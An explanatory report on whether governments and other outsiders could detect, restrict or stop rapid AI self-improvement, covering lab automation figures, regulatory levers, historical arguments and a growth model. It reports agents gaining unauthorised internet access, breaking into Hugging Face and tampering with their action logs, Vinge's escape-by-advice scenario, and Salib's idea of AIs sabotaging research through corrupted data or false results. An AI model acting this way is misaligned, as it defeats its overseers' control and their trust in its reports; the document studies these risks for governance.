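# Whether governments or other outsiders could control a rapidly self-improving AI system

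## What rapid self-improvement is and who might control it from outside

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones, with little or no human work. If this process ran fast, it might lead to an intelligence explosion, a large acceleration of AI progress in which years of advances take months or less. This definition of an intelligence explosion follows *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, two companies that are trying to automate AI research.

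AI systems might design their own successors and still make slow progress, if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Or AI might speed research up a great deal while people still chose what to research. Many people worry about the combination of self-design and rapid progress, because it would take place inside a few private companies and might move too fast for the legislatures, regulators and treaties that would normally deal with it. The question of outside control is whether anyone other than the developer could see, slow, stop or reverse what was happening.

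### Good's argument and the modern loop

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Suppose a machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought that human survival depended on building one early.

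The argument gives a reason to think that the machine could design a better one, but no reason to think that the next one would be much better or would arrive soon. It also assumes a more capable machine than is necessary. A machine that did AI research as well as human researchers would be enough to start the loop, even if it did everything else badly.

Compute means the chips used to make and run AI, and the computing work they do. Training makes a model by using a very large number of chips, sometimes for three months or more, to adjust a huge set of numbers. The finished numbers, called the model's weights, fit in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Running a model is called inference, and it needs far fewer chips than training. An agent is a model that runs with tools, so it can write code, execute it, look at the result and try again for hours at a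 stretch.

In a self-improvement loop, a developer uses AI agents in its own research to write training code, run small experiments and look for cheaper methods. It builds the findings that work into its next model, or into the way it runs the current one, and then puts the improved agents on the same research. They get more done in a day than the old ones did, so the next findings come sooner.

Part of the gain comes from running more agents. Suppose a developer's chips can run 100,000 agents at once, and the agents find a way to run the same model on half the chips. The developer can now run 200,000 agents without buying more chips. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, employ thousands of people. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at research, with running costs like today's, the compute of one such developer could sustain the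 equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

Other factors slow self-improvement. Easy discoveries run out, experiments use up compute, some tasks are hard to automate, and a long training run takes just as long however clever the agents are. Models of how fast self-improvement could go differ mainly in how heavily they weight these factors.

Hardware could also feed the loop, since AI can help design better chips, but that route is slow because manufacturing the chips and constructing the buildings to house them takes years. A software improvement, such as a better algorithm, cleaner data or a more efficient way of running a model, can go back into the research almost at once, which is why Chan and colleagues concentrate on software. Some software improvements pay off only when the next big training run ends, but others, such as faster inference or further training of an existing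 model, can be used sooner.

Outsiders can count new chips or hold them up at factories, customs posts, building sites and grid connections. They have no such checkpoints for a better training method, which may amount to a few changed files on machines that the company already has.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, which reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Code is a poor proxy for research, and Anthropic more or less concedes this. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

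A second, more direct measure is how much AI research AI itself performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes this measure. Chan and colleagues report that Claude led about 1% of the company's research and development work in March 2026 and 26% in August. Leading here means doing most of the work while a person gives broad instructions and supervises. Yang's (杨) *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, a Chinese news report on the same data, adds that about 30,000 agents were working inside Anthropic at once in August, and that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any type of research work measured.

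OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. In September, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Their performance was very uneven. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the same agents failed three quarters of complex coding tasks involving inference.

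These numbers all measure activity inside the company, which can increase without making progress faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the pace of progress itself during an 11-week study of Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with around 80% of the current speed-up. The twofold estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other labs.

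AI research has sped up, and AI is probably the main reason, but nobody has reached full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote in June that "we are not there yet." OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028 and admits that it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, though they are probably getting close to that level.

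The main thing people still contribute is judgement about which problems matter and which results to believe. Anthropic tested part of this judgement by asking models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. On a second set of moments, where the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. These models are still some way from being able to run a laboratory, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

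### The outsiders and their levers

Of the outsiders, the developer's home government has the most power. It can demand information, attach conditions to development, send in inspectors and, if the law allows, order a halt. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider having independent bodies evaluate AI systems before a company uses them internally, or stationing supervisors inside the company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. They also warn that a badly drafted rule could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

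Courts can enforce a government's order with penalties, or suspend it. They can also hear claims from people a developer has harmed. But they act only after someone brings a case, and they are rarely quick.

Auditors have access to a company's information but no authority over the company. Their findings can prompt a government to act or embarrass the company, but the company usually decides what they may examine and publish. For example, METR had far more access than most outsiders get, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

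Suppliers could also exert some control. Chip makers can refuse to sell, which limits growth but doesn't affect chips already installed. Cloud companies that rent out data centres can cut a customer off, or pause particular jobs if they have prepared a way to do it. If a developer owns its data centres, those decisions are its own. Power companies can disconnect a site, but this would also shut down any other services in the same building, such as hospital records or payroll, and backup generators would delay the effect.

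Other states can withhold parts and materials that their own firms make, offer agreements, or make threats. Chan and colleagues want states to decide in advance whether and how to deter a rival from scaling up automated research, because a state that expects to fall hopelessly behind may be tempted to strike first. International bodies can write common standards and check whether states follow them, but they have only the powers that states give them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for the safety policies that labs now adopt voluntarily to become mandatory and to be enforced by auditors, government agencies and international bodies (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

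### Stopping a release and stopping development

A ban on releasing a dangerous model might be enough to prevent misuse by the public, but self-improvement could continue under it. Self-improvement requires only internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, and developers use their new research systems internally first. A company under a release ban would still have the weights and the chips. Losing revenue might eventually slow it down, but it could also give research agents the compute it had set aside for the public.

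Even an order aimed at development can fail if it names a particular model. On 7 August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined work on Astra to higher-security research environments. Over the following week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI reasonably concluded that compute is flexible and will move to other uses when new controls block one.

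This involved one company for one week, under restrictions it chose itself, and shifting work to weaker models may well have slowed its progress somewhat. But anyone who wants to stop the loop from outside would have to say what happens to the chips.

### The five steps of control

To control the process from outside, someone has to notice it, decide to act, restrict it, stop it if restricting it isn't enough, and recover if copies have spread.

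Rapid self-improvement is hard for outsiders to notice because AI companies hold the evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that what outsiders know depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosure. Researchers have begun to propose standard indicators, for example in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). Even good access does not settle whether rapid self-improvement is under way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models were low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

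To decide, someone with authority has to accept the evidence as good enough and act on it before it goes out of date. A pause also needs terms, which Anthropic lists as what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. These would be hard to negotiate during an emergency. The company's research institute has raised the idea of a "fire drill" to test how lab leaders, boards and governments make such decisions.

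Restriction lets the work continue but limits it, for example by capping compute, capping how far capabilities may rise in a given period, or requiring certain systems to run only on networks with no outside connection. It is the only one of the five steps that can come before anyone notices an explosion, since a limit already in force applies regardless. This is one reason Chan and colleagues insist on preparing measures in advance.

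Stopping the system means ending training and shutting down the agents. If everything runs in known data centres with cooperative staff, this mostly requires authority and good preparation. It is harder if the agents are working elsewhere. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised internet access during an internal security evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents took part, and they tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

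Recovery begins when a shutdown at the developer is no longer enough, because someone has stolen the weights or the system has copied them to outside computers. Someone then has to find the copies, cut off their access to chips and repair any damage they have done. The developer may have no more power than anyone else over a copy on someone else's servers.

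## Why regulation is expected to fail, and the main replies

Most of the reasons for expecting outside control to fail predate the AI systems they are now applied to. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) argued that machines more intelligent than humans would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030, and that progress towards them would continue even if every government feared the result. He reasoned that each advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military edge, so a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

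Vinge also doubted that people could lock such a machine up and use only its answers. He compared it to a prisoner whose only link to the outside is a narrow data connection to jailers who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would feel like about half a minute to the jailers, and the prisoner would eventually come up with helpful-sounding advice that led to an escape. But Vinge wrote that because people start the process, they can choose some of its initial conditions, although they may not know which choices are right.

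Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, shared Vinge's expectations but drew the opposite lesson. In a widely discussed 2000 article, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, he called for relinquishment, which meant abandoning the technologies that lead to very powerful AI. He also suggested that scientists and engineers swear a kind of Hippocratic oath against such work. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, gave several reasons why the oath would fail. Many scientists would refuse it because they do not believe Joy's forecast. Governments that want better weapons would not let their scientists keep it, and industry would pay them to break it. Even willing scientists would often not know how to comply, since nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI. A statute would face the same problem, because it has to specify which research it forbids.

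McGinnis, a law professor, thought a treaty was no more promising. He argued that international institutions had failed to verify bans on nuclear weapons, and that AI seemed harder to police because it can be developed in many ways and without a large plant. "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage," he wrote. He doubted that a country could enforce a ban even on its own residents, though he limited this claim to the technology of the time, 2010.

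*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) describes the practical problems a regulator would face. AI research can be discreet, since it needs little visible infrastructure, and diffuse, since the people on one project may live in different countries. It can also be discrete, meaning that strangers build the parts at different times without coordinating. The finished system is often opaque to outsiders. Scherer's example is scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code, which had received more than 18,000 changes by April 2015. On one day that month, its contributors included people in Switzerland, France, India and the United States. He also expected companies to move their research abroad if the rules at home became too intrusive.

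In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) compared plans by how many people they need. He argued that a plan requiring everyone's cooperation fails as soon as one party defects. A plan that needs only a majority can succeed, but it takes years of effort, a lot of luck and a public already willing to listen. He usually preferred plans that a small group could carry out by itself, and thought it far easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to push through a global political change.

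In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, doubts that anyone can control the worldwide development of more capable AI systems. He does not object to rules on how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine. Inspectors can find a nuclear weapons programme because it needs enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials. A biological weapons programme is easier to hide, but it may still leave traces, such as an order for a dangerous DNA sequence or a campaign to vaccinate the attacker's own population. Koonin thinks that AI development leaves no comparable signs, because training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks, from outside, like forecasting the weather.

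Koonin adds that states keep agreements only when doing so requires little sacrifice. Climate treaties from Kyoto to Paris have fallen far short of their aims, and he expects limits on AI to do worse, because AI brings military power as well as money. Democracies would comply publicly while authoritarian states cheated in secret, so a treaty would restrain the states that need it least. Even without a foreign rival, a government would face pressure from doctors, farmers, teachers and software developers who want what AI can do for them. Koonin thinks no administration could resist that pressure indefinitely.

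### Four premises and what they support

Together, these writers argue that outside control would fail because self-improvement would be too fast for governments to follow, too hidden to see, too useful against rivals to give up, and too easily copied to contain. These are separate claims that support separate conclusions.

The speed of self-improvement is a reason to doubt measures that have to be devised after it has begun. Suppose that self-improvement takes four months to go from the first clear signs to a system that nobody can control, and that a government needs six months to gather evidence, pass a law and hire the staff to enforce it. The law would then be enforced two months too late. The legal scholar Gary Marchant calls the general tendency of technology to develop faster than law the "pacing problem", which is different from "pacing" in the sense of deliberately slowing AI down.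 Estimating how long each process would really take requires growth models and evidence of how quickly governments have acted in emergencies. Whatever the estimates, this objection does not apply to measures already in force when self-improvement begins.

Secrecy is mainly a problem for treaties, because no state can safely rely on a ban if it cannot tell whether its rivals are complying. A government can monitor developers at home much more easily, because it knows which companies are at the frontier and where they work, and can demand their records. Koonin agrees, and wants American developers to keep detailed files on capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to read. His weather-forecasting example is also weaker evidence than it seems. A modest training run on rented machines may well go unnoticed, but rapid self-improvement would, at least at first, need as much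 compute as a frontier developer uses, and anyone hiding the process would have to hide that compute too.

The premise about rivalry concerns whether governments would want to act. A government with full power to stop a company may decline to use it for fear of falling behind other countries. Rivalry therefore makes lasting restraint unlikely, whether by one country or by agreement among all of them, but it does not reduce a government's power to stop a company if it decides to.

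How much rivalry matters depends on what the rivals believe. People usually describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building the weapon whatever the other side does. The law professor Peter Salib points out, in a footnote to a paper on self-improving AI, that the race to build advanced AI may be a stag hunt instead. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, and builds only because it isn't confident that the other will. If governments thought that the winner of the race would lose control of what it had built, they would have no reason to want to win, and better verification might be enough to end the race.

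Vinge assumed that even governments in deadly fear would keep competing. This makes most sense if the danger grows in small steps, with each new model only slightly more useful and slightly more dangerous than the last, so that no single step frightens a government enough to give up the advantage. Chan and colleagues' finding that the gains from automated research are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion fits this gradual pattern rather well.

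The researcher Carl Shulman made a more hopeful case in *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009), arguing that the unusual stakes could give states a reason to cooperate as well as a reason to race. Koonin's history is also less discouraging than he suggests. He says that efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons slowed it without preventing it. A similar result with AI would be a failure for someone who wants a permanent ban, but a success for someone who wants another two years to make the systems safer, if that time were used well. His point about doctors and farmers concerns limits that last indefinitely, and the public would have to give up much less during a halt of a few months at a handful of companies.

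Any regulatory success is temporary because AI methods and weights can be copied. A government may stop the leading company and then find the same methods at the next one, or the leader's own weights on servers abroad. People often compare AI with computer viruses for this reason. But running copied weights still requires chips, and older writers tended to confuse contributing to AI with leading it. Improving scikit-learn in 2015 took only a laptop, which would not have been enough to run an automated laboratory.

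Scherer described how AI research could scatter, but he also observed that large companies were already doing much of it. Google had just spent $500 million on DeepMind, a British AI company, and other technology firms were investing heavily. He concluded that effective regulation should therefore be possible. His account of where research happens has proved more accurate than McGinnis's garage example. Yudkowsky's objection to plans that need everyone's cooperation is also weaker if "everyone" means only the few companies that can afford to take part.

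Koonin replies that banks submit to supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company could leave the country, spread its work around or publish its models' weights. Leaving would be slow for a company with thousands of staff and large data centres, but publishing the weights could take an afternoon, and no later order could undo it. This makes publication a serious threat to a regulator, although a company that carried it out would give its main asset to its competitors.

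Together, the four premises make a strong case that no government can guarantee that nobody will ever build a self-improving AI. They make a much weaker case that outsiders could not delay the first such system, interrupt it, or attach conditions to it. Most of these authors were arguing against permanent and universal bans, and they are probably right about those.

### Acting before the process starts

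Suppose a rule already forbids a developer from moving more than a set share of its chips to automated research until an inspector approves. Delay then favours the government, because the company has to wait for approval, whereas without the rule the government would have to wait for a law. Faster research does not weaken the rule, provided that the company obeys it and that it covers the right activity.

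Scherer makes the same distinction in legal terms. He worries that an AI system might do things its makers could not foresee or undo, which would make rules that apply only after the harm nearly useless against a catastrophe. But he adds that this does not make it harder to direct development beforehand. He proposed that an agency certify AI systems as safe. The makers of certified systems would face limited liability for accidents, while the makers of uncertified ones would have to pay for any harm they caused, even if they had not been careless. The scheme is sensible for products, but it would do little about a system that a company used only in its own research, where there might be no injured customer to sue until very late.

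The harder problem with acting early is that regulators know too little. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can easily change its course but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. A government that regulates self-improvement in advance avoids acting too late, but it has to guess what the harms will be.

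A rule that names a particular test score could catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones, and developers would learn to keep their systems just under that score. A vaguer rule, such as a ban on "autonomous self-improvement", would lead to disputes about what it covers. It might even apply to a compiler, the program that turns written code into something a machine can run, because compilers make software faster without human help.

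A government can make some preparations without knowing how the next breakthrough will work. It can decide in advance who has the authority to order a halt, what a developer must report and how quickly, and which officials will have the training and security clearance to read the reports. Koonin, despite his doubts, recommends much of this. He likes the idea of supervising AI companies as examiners supervise banks, with continuous contact, confidential disclosure and the power to require fixes before a crisis. He rejects requiring approval before release, because approval implies that the government could stop the technology, and he warns that even record-keeping can turn into "compliance theater".

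Koonin's position is a little awkward, because an examiner who can require a company to fix its research systems can probably also require it to switch one off for a while, at least within the examiner's own country. He is right that this would not bind the rest of the world. Whether a pause would be enough depends on how far ahead the supervised company is and what other developers do during the pause.

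In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a state which saw an intelligence explosion coming would probably try to take over any promising project on its territory, and might use espionage or force against projects elsewhere. Rivalry between states would give a government more reason to control a company, because a government that fears foreign powers also has good reason to fear a private firm that might soon outmatch it. But the prediction depends on the government seeing the explosion coming, and a state that seized a project to win a race might not slow it down.

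McGinnis dismissed bans and wanted the US government to act early by funding what he called friendly AI, meaning systems that would not use their independence to harm people. He admitted that the government knew too little to write detailed requirements or even define the goal, so he proposed that panels of scientists, like those that award medical research grants, pick projects that advanced AI and built in safeguards. If the friendly systems kept a head start in computing power, they could help find defences against the others. Private companies have since taken the lead that his plan assigned to publicly supported research, so a government that wants friendly AI now has to persuade or compel those companies to build it.

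### Doubts about the process itself

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this debate starts from a mistaken picture of AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A new method may appear suddenly, but hospitals, courts and factories take years to test it and reorganise their work around it. On this view, people will have time to adapt, and familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access will do much to keep AI under control. Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, ahead of attempts to stop capable AI from spreading. Koonin also recommends resilience, but he does so because he thinks control is impossible, whereas they think drastic control is mostly unnecessary and could do damage by concentrating power.

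The "normal technology" account is most convincing about the wider economy. It is less convincing about AI research, because an AI company can adopt its own tools within weeks, without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to do so. Within a few months of 2026, Anthropic's model came to lead far more of the company's research. But a model can lead more of the research without making progress explosively faster. METR tentatively found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. That is a large increase, but regulators have coped with industries that doubled their pace, and someone who holds the "normal technology" view can accept the finding without much difficulty.

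Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, questions the assumption, made by Good and many later writers, that an AI able to improve itself would do so because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts the usual reasons for thinking that a very capable AI could be dangerous to its makers. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI has the goals its makers intended (the alignment problem), and an AI with other goals might find it useful to gather resources and resist shutdown. Salib argues that an AI building a more capable successor would face the same danger, since it would risk creating a stronger competitor.

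He illustrates the possibilities with an AI whose task is to make paper clips. Suppose it builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new system may take apart the old one's hardware for the metal. Giving the successor the same task may not help, because if each system gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for materials. Even a shared reward can fail, because training does not reliably produce the goal that the designers wrote down. The first AI may have come to value bending metal into clips, while its successor may discover that casting them is quicker and come to value casting. The successor would then make more paper clips, but not by the method the first AI valued.

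Researchers have seen simple versions of this drift. In one experiment that Salib describes, they trained an AI in a virtual world to open locked chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so picking up every key helped. They then put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. It still collected all of them before opening the last chest, because it had learned to treat keys as valuable in themselves.

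Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gained three abilities: recognising the danger of a more capable successor, building one, and aligning one with its own goals. Salib thinks they would probably arrive in that order, because recognising the danger requires only part of the understanding needed to build a successor, and there are many more ways to build a capable system than a capable and aligned one. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way."

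Salib's argument depends heavily on that condition. In the loop that companies are now building, people decide to make the next model and instruct agents to work on it, and the plan does not depend on the agents' preferences. Salib says in a footnote that his argument does not cover people who improve AI using AI tools that lack awareness of their own goals, which he calls a serious danger. His argument also requires systems that hold their goals firmly enough to protect them from a successor. An AI that simply did what its developer asked would have no such motive. So far, any reluctance among the agents has not stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from giving them more of the research.

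Even if later systems did behave as Salib expects, a regulator could hardly rely on them as a safeguard. He suggests that a few AIs might cooperate to prevent people from building better ones, by corrupting data, planting bugs or producing false results that mislead researchers. This would slow self-improvement, but a system that can sabotage its developer's research is already outside its developer's control. The restraint would also end once the AIs worked out how to align their successors with themselves.

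### How AI researchers divide

The people who build these systems also disagree about them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, nine came from universities, three from other companies and two from nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves.

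Yet in 16 of the interviews, researchers expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds. They mentioned shortages of compute or data, and many thought that AI would find it harder to choose good ideas than to carry them out. With only 25 people interviewed, at least 11 of these doubters must also have ranked automated research among the worst risks. They had reasons to worry that did not depend on an explosion. Researchers said in 18 interviews that automating research would make other AI dangers worse, and in 17 that society would adapt too slowly, both of which could result from a moderate speed-up.

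Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One company researcher said that colleagues had repeatedly seen objections turn out to be false. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI, and sceptics added that companies have investors to impress. One participant said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some of the difference is probably self-selection, since people who believe strongly in rapid progress have more reason to join a company pursuing it.

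These counts do not measure how common each view is in the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom about 14% took part, and recruited partly through personal contacts and workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. People who thought the topic silly had little reason to spend an hour on an interview. A single researcher drew up the themes, and an AI system, Claude, sorted the participants' positions on several questions. The interviews took place before the rapid automation of 2026, which may have changed some minds in either direction.

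The researchers were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if a system crossed them. One said that checking compliance would be "a nightmare", and others thought that enforcement would take an unjustifiable amount of surveillance. They also complained that a line could be drawn too early and block useful work, or too late to help, which is almost exactly Collingridge's dilemma. A former company researcher gave red lines qualified support, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

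Almost all of the researchers favoured transparency, for example through mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Many also expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves. The number is given as 17 of 25 in the paper's abstract, but in the detailed results only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this, while a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected companies to keep the systems internal usually reasoned that a company would not want to give its competitors a research tool, and that it could make better use of scarce chips by running the system itself. A reporting rule that applied only to released models would not cover the systems that most worried these researchers.

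## How fast AI could improve compared with how fast governments act

AI researchers who doubt that progress could become explosive often point out that good ideas get harder to find and that compute is scarce. Economists have a growth model that quantifies the first problem. The model describes what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research, which no company has achieved, and gives a rough idea of how long a government would then have to act.

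### The growth model

Let A be the quality of a developer's software, meaning how much AI capability the developer gets from a fixed stock of chips. Let E be the amount of research labour, whether it comes from people or from AI agents. Chan and colleagues write the rate of improvement as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, they make less than twice as much, because some of them duplicate others' work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a research staff of constant size would improve the software by the same percentage every year. If it is higher, the percentage shrinks as the software gets better, because the staff have used up the easy ideas.

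In most industries research labour grows slowly, since companies have to find and train people. After full automation, AI agents do the research, and better software directly increases the amount of labour available. To estimate the starting workforce, Chan and colleagues begin with the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI can generate in a day. They divide this by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model produces on a task that would take a researcher one working day. The result is 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way.

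The model sets E in proportion to A, so software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour. This is natural when an improvement makes agents cheaper to run. When it makes them cleverer instead, the modeller has to decide how many ordinary researchers a clever one is worth, and Chan and colleagues admit that assuming proportionality may be questionable there.

With E proportional to A, the growth rate g, which is the percentage by which software improves in a given period, comes to

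g = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Write m for λ−β. A 1% rise in A changes g by about m per cent, and A itself grows at the rate g, so g grows at the rate m times g:

dg/dt = m × g²

If m is positive, progress speeds up, and the faster it is, the more it speeds up. If m is zero, software keeps improving at a constant percentage rate. If m is negative, progress fades even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising. For example, with a λ of 0.8 and a β of 1, each doubling of software quality takes about 15% longer than the one before. Each doubling also doubles the workforce, but new ideas get harder to find faster than the extra workers can make up for. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β, so r is above 1 exactly when m is above 0.

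### What the estimates of r imply

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so m is 0.39. At that value, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

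They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements alone now take to double the efficiency of training. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. All nine together take 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This result holds only if r stays at its estimated level while software becomes about 500 times better, and nothing else slows progress. The estimates of r are also very uncertain. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three the data are compatible with progress that fades.

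The average λ of 1.40 is also a little strange, because it means that doubling the research staff would multiply its output by 2.6. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, follows the usual assumption that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about two years instead of a year and a half. If β stays at 1.01 instead, r falls just below 1 and there is no speed-up.

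The estimates could be too high or too low. The data come from years in which companies were also buying far more chips, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on the chips. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its initial training, which lowers their values of r. They may also miss the value of quality, since a million mediocre researchers might not find what one brilliant researcher would. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which could bias the result in either direction. Economists have mostly checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year, and growth in an intelligence explosion would be far faster.

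On this evidence, r seems more likely than not to be above 1. The 17-month figure is much less reliable because it depends on the difference between two numbers that nobody has measured well.

### What could slow it down

The model leaves out chips, which agents need both to think and to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop rapid self-improvement. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that it would if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs.

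If researchers must test a new method at a hundredth of the scale of the biggest run before they can trust it, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of trials a year. A thousand times more researchers would mostly wait for the same chips. Better algorithms alone would not shorten the wait, since they reduce the computing power needed for the trial and the full run in the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some results from very small runs, and automated research might improve those predictions. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which effect is stronger.

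Training data may also run short. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have worked around this by letting models learn from their own attempts, which a computer can check. This approach also suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change a model and see whether it improves. It suits biology less, because feedback there is slower and more expensive.

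Some research tasks may resist automation. If agents did 90% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would be ten times faster, and making the agents better at their share would not speed it up further. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson and colleagues found that explosive growth is possible in principle despite such bottlenecks, if automation spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. Chan and colleagues know of no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will matter.

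*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that physical experiments would also limit how fast AI could improve, because even a superintelligent system would have to wait for the results. Luuk, who works on machine learning at Pfizer, simulated agents that searched for improvements by testing one idea at a time. More intelligent agents were more likely to pick the best available idea, but their tests took just as long. An agent that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time to find every improvement with quick digital tests, and 902 with tests that took 100 times longer.

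Because Luuk built the simulation so that intelligence could not shorten a test, it shows little more than the consequences of that assumption. The assumption is reasonable for cell cultures or new materials, but much weaker for AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers. Luuk concedes that purely digital work is an exception. His argument therefore implies that governments would have more time between the arrival of a very capable system and the new drugs or weapons it might invent, but little extra time between one AI system and the next.

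### Growth in steps

If the growth equation continued to hold beyond the tenfold speed-up, the doublings would become so short that infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. Nobody expects this to happen. Ord explains what would prevent it by looking at the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one system to its improved successor.

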